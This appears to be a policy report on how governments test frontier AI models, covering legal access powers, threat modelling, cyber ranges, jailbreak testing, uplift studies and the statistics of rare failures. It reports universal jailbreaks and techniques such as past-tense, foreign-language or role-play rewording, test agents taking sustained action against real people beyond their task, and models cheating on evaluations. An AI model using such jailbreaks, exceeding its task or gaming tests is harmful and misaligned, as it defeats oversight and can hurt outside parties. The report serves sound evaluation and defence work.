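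### Powers to demand a model or block it

A law could give officials the power to demand information about a model, test it, or keep it off the market. UK AISI has none of these powers, and CAISI's agreements give it access only with the developers' consent.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring access by law. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if a model may pose a risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through an API or to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

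The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Act does not make developers wait for an official test before launch. Developers of the most capable models must carry out their own evaluations, including adversarial tests, and the Commission can step in if it doubts the results. The Commission's strongest powers are likely to matter most after release.

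The European Commission's powers under the AI Act also depend on a developer wanting to sell in Europe. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a threat to remove it from the European market would have had little effect. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not hold the Commission's powers, so its case did not test the law, but it shows that Europe was still negotiating for access weeks after those powers were due to start.

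British plans for a frontier AI law have faded. While Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle told technology companies that an AI bill would focus on large language models and make the institute an arm's-length government body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In March 2025 a minister, asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, still spoke of an "ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When an MP asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament). Ministers gave much the same answer in October 2025 and January 2026.

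Ministers now speak more urgently about the risks, but they have not promised a right to test. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of advanced AI. Narayan proposed considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services. According to Muncaster, the amendments would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. Officials could use such reports to decide what to test for, but the reports arrive after something has gone wrong. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This diplomatic aim would not oblige a company to hand over a model.

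The June export restrictions showed that the US government can already stop an American company from supplying a model abroad, but that power does not include a right to test the model or block its release at home. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, though in October his administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

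A future American law might let the government block a release only after proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would protect developers from arbitrary bans, a reasonable concern after the abrupt restrictions in June. But officials would struggle to prove such a risk without testing the model thoroughly, and a company about to lose a launch would have good reason to contest their evidence. The power to block a release would therefore be hard to use unless the government also had a dependable right to test models.

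### Whether access should be compulsory

Critics argue that the voluntary system fails when testing matters most, because a careless developer, or one with an embarrassing model, can decline to take part. A company that does take part can offer a less revealing version of the model or too little time to test it, and the evaluators can do little except complain. After the Mythos 5.1 release, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing.

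Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that developers have handed over unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which few governments could have specified in law when this work began. NIST describes its agreements as flexible enough to respond quickly to new advances, whereas a statute could fix a definition of frontier AI that soon goes out of date. Companies may also be more candid with a partner than with an inspector. Business groups tend to prefer the voluntary approach. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance welcomed the May agreements and CAISI's role in bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

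A law could preserve that cooperation by setting a minimum, such as access to a version of the model without safeguards and a few weeks of testing, and leaving developers free to offer more. Officials could update the technical details without new legislation. The risk to candour is more serious, because a company that expects its disclosures to lead to a fine will show them to its lawyers first. Keeping the evaluators separate from the regulator that imposes penalties would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the regulator would want to see the evaluators' findings.

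Britain prefers to regulate AI at the point of use. This works well for a companion chatbot, which a regulator can reasonably judge as a finished product, with its actual users and settings. It works poorly for a model that helps people build weapons or break into networks, because the danger comes from the model's underlying ability, which can spread across many products. The best chance to keep such a model out of circulation comes before a regulator sees it in use.

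Jurisdiction is the hardest problem for any country outside the United States. If Britain had had a testing law in September, Anthropic might have faced a British demand for access to Mythos 5.1 and an American request to withhold it. The American government has far more power over an American company. Britain could make testing a condition of sale, but a developer could launch elsewhere first. British customers would then lack the model, but foreign attackers could still use it against British targets.

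Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change is more pessimistic, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that any British strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The quick return of access counts against the most pessimistic version of this view, since the White House evidently saw some value in British testing or goodwill. But the episode also supports McBride's broader point, because Washington decided both to suspend access and to restore it.

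If evaluators could veto releases, the public might also take their silence as approval, even though they cannot prove that a model is safe. They would need enough staff to test every model the law covered, or they would delay releases. A narrower law could guarantee evaluators access for a fixed period and leave the release decision to the developer or a separate regulator. This would stop domestic companies from opting out and give evaluators more freedom to report problems. For Britain and Australia, whose evaluators need access to models built mainly in the United States, such a law would work only if the US government agreed.

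## Deciding what to test for and running the tests

Even with full access, no evaluation body can test everything a model might do. A team of specialists may have the model for two weeks, while users may later try it on weapons research, fraud, politics, schoolwork and much else. The body has to choose what to test for well before the model arrives, because a good test can take months to build.

### Setting priorities

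A body can rank risks by how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, whether only a state can test for it, and whether somebody else already does. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives a rule of thumb that covers all of these except likelihood, perhaps because nobody can estimate it well for an attack that has never happened. The institute looked for risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and work that would not duplicate other people's.

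Yet the ranking of risks can depend on how likely each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots seriously harm 10,000 children a year, and that a new model creates a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that harms ten million people. The expected harm from each is then 10,000 people a year. Lowering the chance of the attack to one in 10,000 makes the expected harm from chatbots ten times greater than that from the attack, while raising it to one in 100 does the reverse. Testers can find out whether a model would help with such an attack, but they learn little about how many people would attempt it.

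The other two considerations usually favour the rarer, larger risks. Only a state can check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons, whereas regulators, charities and journalists already look into everyday harms. But a regulator may have authority over chatbots and still lack the staff or access to test them before release, so an evaluation body should find out whether others can do the work before leaving a subject to them.

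The Australian government tries to cover both kinds of risk. Charlton described two "horizons" of AI safety. The first is everyday harm, such as games, apps and chatbots that are unsafe for children, faulty medical devices, and automated decisions about welfare payments that nobody can explain. The second is frontier risk, which includes help with biological weapons, chatbots that influence what millions of people believe, and systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Charlton argued that good policy doesn't neglect one for the other.

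In practice, the Australian AISI focuses more on risks from frontier AI than on near-term harm. Charlton treated near-term harm mainly as work for regulators, whom the institute supports, and both research projects he mentioned in the speech concern advanced systems.

The UK body has been more open about putting security first. Its blog posts from January to October 2026 are mainly about hacking, the behaviour of AI agents and ways of running evaluations, with a few on subjects such as chatbot flattery and workplace productivity. None of the titles mentions children, though UK AISI described its work on AI-generated abuse material in December 2025 and may have good reason to publish little about it. So far, the two countries differ more in their stated aims than in the work their institutes have made public.

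A body also has to choose which models to test. UK AISI started with those likely to match or beat the best existing models, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. The method suits hacking and biology, where the most capable model is usually the most dangerous. It suits child safety less well, because an older image model or a cheap companion chatbot may do more harm than the most advanced model.

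### From a threat to a test

Once an evaluation body has picked a subject such as hacking, it has to decide what to measure. It can do this through threat modelling, which UK AISI calls risk modelling, by tracing a path from something a model can do to a real-world harm. For example, it might trace how a model's hacking ability could help a small criminal gang break into companies' networks and extort money from them.

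Evaluators first work out who the attackers are and what they can already do. This gang can buy stolen passwords and use ready-made hacking software, but it has no expert. Evaluators then identify what stops the attackers. The obstacle here is probably the long middle part of the attack, when someone has to explore the network, work out which machines give access to others, and try something else when a technique fails.

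The third step is to ask what the model would add to the help the gang could get from a search engine, a criminal forum or last year's model. It adds little if it only explains hacking more clearly, but if it can carry out the middle of the attack alone, it replaces the expert the gang lacks. A quiz about hacking would not distinguish between these cases, so testers need a simulated network.

Finally, before running the test, the body decides which result would change somebody's decision. For example, if the model completes the simulated attack in most attempts, the developer might limit it to vetted customers and the government might warn companies to improve their defences. People can easily explain away an unwelcome result if they haven't agreed on a threshold in advance. If no result would change a decision, the testers' time is better spent on a different test.

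In 2024 UK AISI described such thresholds as a long-term goal. Developers have since set their own, and government testers can check whether models reach them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", a threshold the company had set itself. UK AISI said its results supported that rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks, told them to reassess their resilience.

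The threat model also affects the details of a test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if a novice wrote them, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. If several skills would help the attacker, the test has to cover all of them, because a model that is weak at one kind of hacking may be strong at another. When the real task is too dangerous to try, testers use a harmless substitute and ask specialists whether it is close enough. When the danger is a chatbot's effect on a child, there may be no attacker, so testers first work out which children are exposed and what state they are likely to be in.

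### Question sets

The quickest method is to give the model a long exam. Specialists write questions and a marking guide, the model answers each question several times, and a second AI model grades the answers against the guide. Human experts also mark some of the answers to check the automatic grader. The model's score is the share of marks it earns, which testers usually compare with the score of human experts on the same questions.

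UK AISI has two private test sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. The questions are hard enough that people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2022, models did much worse than the biologists. By 2025, the best model scored about 60% higher than they did, which implies a score of roughly 61%.

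Every frontier model the institute tested in 2025 beat the experts on questions about why an experiment went wrong. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. The ability to diagnose failed experiments is more worrying than general knowledge, because a novice working alone has nobody else to ask when an experiment fails.

Testers can run such exams on a new model in a few days and cover many subjects. But exams don't resemble the way people use models, and UK AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Testers use them mainly to decide what to examine more closely.

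### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model has to carry out a task using tools, such as a command line. Testers connect it to the tools through software called a scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can check the answer automatically, and testers measure how often the model succeeds.

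UK AISI tests models on 96 short cyber tasks. It grades the tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them, from that of a data analyst with little knowledge of hacking to that of an expert with more than ten years in the field. For longer attacks, it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. Testers count how many steps of the attack a model completes, so they can measure its progress even when it doesn't finish.

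The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, where two OpenAI models completed a network attack with their cyber safeguards off. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger defences than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for the model to find. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

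Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, a dozen runs of the newer model would cost about $2,000, far less than five months of expert work on the range. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Overall scores can hide important differences between models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier open model. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. A defender who saw only the overall scores would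 probably overestimate the danger to browsers.

Agent tasks can also cause harm. During a cyber evaluation that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people and organisations, far outside their task. The institute had given them that access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened the controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and that it could resume most of the work. The pause lasted through September, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1, so the institute probably could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on that model even with access to it.

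### Safeguard tests

Specialists test safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. They also check the quality of the answers, because a model may comply and still give useless information. They usually measure the strength of the safeguards by how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak that reliably produces answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

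UK AISI spent six hours testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and found a jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

The number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards is an easy measure to understand, but it depends on who does the work and with what tools. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team that uses it might break a model faster than last year's team did, even if the safeguards have improved. To compare two models fairly, testers need to attack both with the same methods.

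The result also applies only to the kind of request the testers tried. Companies have put most effort into preventing biological misuse, and UK AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects. If testers need seven hours to get past a model's safeguards on pathogens, they may still get past those on fraud or self-harm quickly.

### Studies of people using the model

Unlike these methods, human uplift studies directly measure whether a person does better with the model than without it. Researchers give everyone the same task, randomly assign people to work with or without AI, and compare how many in each group succeed.

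*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a large study of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked alone for up to eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, a set of techniques for making an organism such as a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use the internet, and the other group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so any difference was unlikely to come from the training. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the core set of tasks.

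An earlier British study seems to point the other way. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who used only the internet. Because odds differ from probabilities, their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. For instance, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this odds ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group had.

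The two results are compatible, because the first study tested laboratory work and the second tested writing. A novice with a good written procedure may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells are dying. A trial of 153 people may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more often were more likely to succeed, though this may be because they were more diligent.

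These studies come closest to answering the question governments care about, but they are too slow to use before a release. Hong and colleagues published their results on mid-2025 models in February 2026, by which time developers had released much stronger ones. An evaluation body can still use such a study to learn what exam score corresponds to real uplift, and then watch for that score in new models.

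### The Frontier AI Trends Report and later results

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes UK AISI's report as an accessible account of what frontier systems can and cannot do. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems, mainly language models released between 2022 and October 2025. UK AISI did not name the models or companies in its results, so readers can see how frontier capabilities changed but cannot compare developers. Testers usually ran each task ten times on each model.

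The most widely useful measure is the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In early 2023 the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they managed tasks that take more than an hour. UK AISI estimated that the length was doubling about every eight months and said it might be doubling faster.

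The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, success rose from under 5% to over 40%. The report also included a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year and 4% did so daily.

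The best-known figures on safeguards compare two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second, a roughly 40-fold increase. This is real progress, but the ratio overstates how general it was. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the testers had to develop the later attack themselves. The ratio also covers only two models, in the best-defended subject. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested and almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Safeguards seem to improve when a developer works on them, and developers cannot expect a more capable model to have better safeguards automatically.

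The institute soon shortened its estimate for cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. It used a stricter standard, success on 80% of attempts, but its earlier estimate was eight months under either standard, so the change reflects faster progress. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

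Two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded that trend, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In April, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. A later version solved the six longest tasks in the institute's short suite on every attempt, even though testers limited how much text it could process. The longest of those tasks would take an expert about 12 hours. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon.

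The cyber ranges remained useful tests for only a little longer. The same later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. UK AISI built harder ranges in response, but in its December results two models solved the hardest one on the first attempt. The institute can say with confidence that models' hacking ability is growing quickly, but it can no longer measure the limits of the best models with its tests.

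There is no equally clear update on safeguards. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the earlier seven do not form a trend, because the GPT-5.5 tests concerned hacking and the earlier ones concerned biology. Safeguards on open-weight models remain far behind. In the joint British and American evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber work and its safeguards did not prevent it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task, but testers needed only to ask again.

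### Ten days with one model

In 2024, UK AISI started with quick automated tests and did more intensive work only where the results were surprising or worrying. It allowed one or two weeks for the automated stage, including checks and reporting, another one or two weeks for manual work, and several weeks for the deepest testing. A developer close to launch may not give it that long, so the stages have to overlap.

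The illustrative schedule below assumes that a team has ten working days with both the public version of a model and a version without safeguards, and compares this with a five-day schedule.

| Work | With ten days | With five days |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the model and check the set-up | Day 1 | Morning of day 1 |
| Question sets and short agent tasks | Days 2–3, in every priority area | Days 1–2, in every priority area |
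| Simulated network attacks | Days 2–6, ten runs | Days 2–4, five runs |
| Safeguard tests | Days 2–7, on three kinds of harmful request | Days 2–4, on the most dangerous kind |
| Improving the scaffold and prompts, with experts reading the records | Days 4–7, in the two most worrying areas | Dropped |
| Repeating surprising results and reviewing the findings | Day 8 | Morning of day 5 |
| Reporting to the developer | Day 9, with urgent faults reported at once | Afternoon of day 5, with urgent faults reported at once |
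| Retesting a first fix | Day 10 | Dropped |

UK AISI does much of its work before testing starts, preparing its tests, methods and comparison scores and drafting a report to complete once it has results. Before and during testing, it wants the developer to explain the model's abilities and planned safeguards and to share the developer's own test results. Evaluators may also ask the developer not to record their prompts, to keep the test questions secret.

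Testers start the network attacks early because they take a long time. Constantin reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. The twelve runs had a median length of more than 15 hours, too long to fit into four days one after another, so the testers must have run several at once.

With five days, the team would still test every priority area, because a serious surprise could appear in any of them. It would also keep some safeguard testing, since the developer can often fix those faults before launch. It would mainly be less sure of what the model cannot do, because it could repeat each test fewer times. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence and assuming the attempts are independent. If it fails all five of five attempts, the rate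 could be as high as 45%. By contrast, one successful run is enough to show that the model can do the task.

Dropping the work on scaffolds has a similar effect. UK AISI once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one leading model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Even ten days is too short to repeat this work for every model, so testers mostly reuse a set-up that worked on an earlier one. With five days, they would have little chance to check whether that set-up suits the new model.

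Some work fits neither schedule. An eight-week laboratory study takes far too long, as does testing the weeks of conversation that may precede harm to a child. Tests for abuse imagery need authorised staff and separate arrangements. An evaluation body has to plan all this work as continuing projects, or it will keep postponing it whenever a new model arrives.

Evaluation bodies can gain time by doing most of the testing on an earlier version of the model and using the final days to check what has changed, an option UK AISI was considering in 2024. However, the final version may be considerably better. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that an earlier one had failed to complete, so a body using this method would need to repeat at least its hardest tests on the version the developer intends to release.

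## Why a reassuring test result can be wrong

A model can pass a test because it is safe or because the test missed the problem, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. They can easily reduce some sources of error, but others remain however carefully they work.

### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because testers stopped it too soon. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write. The cap keeps costs down, but it cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first.

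In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security firm Irregular raised these token caps. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. Each attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

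Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a limit that suited last year's model may badly understate what this year's can do. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete cyber tasks about two hours long with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks 14 hours long at the same reliability. The institute had used the smaller budget when it estimated that this task length was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

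If a model's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, the score shows only the minimum the model can do. Testers can try several token budgets and stop when extra tokens no longer raise the score. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so a larger budget would have wasted money.

Refusals and faulty tool use can also look like inability in a summary score. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports finding both among 6,390 transcripts that staff analysed. Testers may also have a weakened copy of the model without knowing it, because a hosting company may compress the model or reduce the amount of text it can process. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the international network of evaluation bodies, recommends comparing early scores with the developer's own and investigating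 large gaps.

### Too little time

A team with little time may try each prompt only once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt. A single answer matched the majority verdict on about 92.5% of prompts, and using three answers per prompt raised this to 95%.

Repeating prompts does not reveal faults that take a long time to appear. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring that wider use. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing a model in stages and monitoring each stage, and evaluators can state how long they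 had to test the model.

Models can also behave differently under test than in ordinary use. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating had attempted it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the tighter controls that followed the containment incident in the institute's own cyber tests that month, as well as new checks to confirm that models can solve each task as intended.

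### A changed model or a different product

A test result applies only to the version of the model that evaluators tested. Before or after launch, the developer may retrain the model, connect it to web search or let it process longer documents. In 2024, UK AISI listed such changes as reasons to test again. It also listed outside advances, such as a new way around safeguards, which can make a result out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

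Users can change open-weight models themselves. In October 2026 UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins, was an effective safeguard. But it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data).

Evaluators can check whether a model has changed since testing by comparing the version they tested with the released one, provided the developer identifies both. They can also rerun a short set of tests after every change. These tests should cover areas the developer did not mean to alter, because fixing one fault can weaken a safeguard elsewhere.

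Even an unchanged model may behave differently inside a product. The company building the product may add filters, a memory of earlier chats, a store of documents, and tools for taking action. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of invented facts. A general-purpose model might make up a historical event, a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund.

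The filters, memory and tools added to a model can make the product safer or more dangerous than the model alone. Singapore AISI recommends that testers use the product as customers do, with these additions in place, but keep it away from live systems. If it fails, they can test the parts separately to find which one needs fixing. A test can differ even more from real use when the law allows evaluators only indirect methods, as it may for abuse imagery.

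### Test questions seen in training

The web text developers train models on may include published test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. Contamination inflates scores on tests of knowledge, so a model may, for example, look better at giving health advice than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the same effect would produce a false alarm.

In a safeguard test, a model may refuse the published prompts because it has learned to recognise their wording. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. If a model refuses nearly all the familiar prompts but answers many new ones, its good score is weak evidence of how it will respond to a determined user.

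Testers can reduce contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private, but then outsiders cannot check the questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a compromise from the Canadian institute, which favours publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding dangerous question sets and jailbreak details.

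### The arithmetic of rare failures

A test without any of these faults can still miss a rare failure. If each attempt independently has probability p of getting harmful output from the model, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate after a clean test to be the rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. For a large number of attempts, n, that rate is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean.

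| Independent attempts, all without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

A low failure rate can be misleading because people can try again. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In 300 attempts, it is 95%.

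Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when a model has millions of users. Suppose that 10 million people use a model and one in 1,000 of them makes a single harmful request each month. At a 1% failure rate, the model would give 100 harmful answers a month. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would give about one a year. One a year might be acceptable if the harmful answer is an insult, but not if it contains workable instructions for making a pathogen.

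Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure, but the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Such sets can still detect common failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, a 520-prompt test has only a 0.5% chance of finding no failures.

### Why real attempts do not follow the formula

The formula assumes that test prompts are a random sample of what people will ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, though, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers type. Researchers have no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

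Test prompts are often not independent either, because testers write many of them from the same templates. If 300 prompts come in groups of ten variations, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give roughly as much information as 158 independent prompts. The highest plausible failure rate then rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If an expert adjusts each prompt after seeing the last reply, the whole series counts as one independent attempt.

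Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every harmful prompt works once in 100 tries, so repeating any one of them 100 times would give the 63% chance above. But it could also mean that one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. Repeating a prompt then wouldn't raise the chance of success, but whoever found the working prompt could post it online, and the failure would quickly become common as others used it.

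Testers can learn more from each question by asking it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce harmful output, even when a single answer looked safe. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest of these probabilities rise roughly in a straight line as the number of questions grows. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to much larger numbers of questions.

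One study used 900 questions to try to predict the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a likely problem, but not to certify a model as safe. The method also assumes that the test questions are like those asked in real use and that attackers do not adapt.

Skilled attacks can provide far more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur illustrates this with an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would when the failure rate in question is one in 1,000. To know that a campaign is this good, testers would first have to try it on a model they know has the dangerous ability.

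### False alarms

Tests can also make a harmless model look dangerous. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the prompts can fit those questions unusually well and inflate the score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score. An automatic grader can also inflate the score by giving credit for a confident but useless answer.

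Another cause is treating a striking example as a pattern. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a UK AISI review of tests for scheming, which is when a model secretly works against the people using it. The review found that many tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. A control might be the same scenario without any reason to deceive. If the model gives false answers just as often in the control, it is probably making mistakes rather than scheming.

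Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a body runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testers should therefore repeat an alarming result on new questions before treating it as established. They can still tell the developer at once, as long as they explain that the finding is provisional.

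A false alarm can delay a useful product or lead the developer to add filters that block legitimate requests. Under a voluntary agreement, several false alarms could make a developer less willing to share its next model. But a missed danger may do far more harm than a delay, so an evaluation body should try harder to avoid missed dangers than false alarms.

Kaur shows how to use this judgement to calculate how many tests are needed. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The evidence must then favour safety by 100 to one to justify release. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means 0.5%, testers need 915 attempts without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, they need 9,204. For the rarest and worst harms, no practical number of prompts is enough, so the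 evaluation body has to rely on other evidence.

### How to word a result

Evaluators should say how uncertain a result is, but NIST notes that many reports comparing models ignore uncertainty. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials.

Even exact figures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between about 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

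"We found no harmful output" is too vague, and "the model is safe" claims too much. A more useful statement about a hypothetical fraud test would be: "We made 300 independent attempts on the 3 March version, with all safeguards on, and none succeeded. If real attempts resemble ours, the success rate is probably below 1%. We tested only in English, and the developer has since changed the filters." A minister could see from this what the result covers, and the developer would know what to retest.

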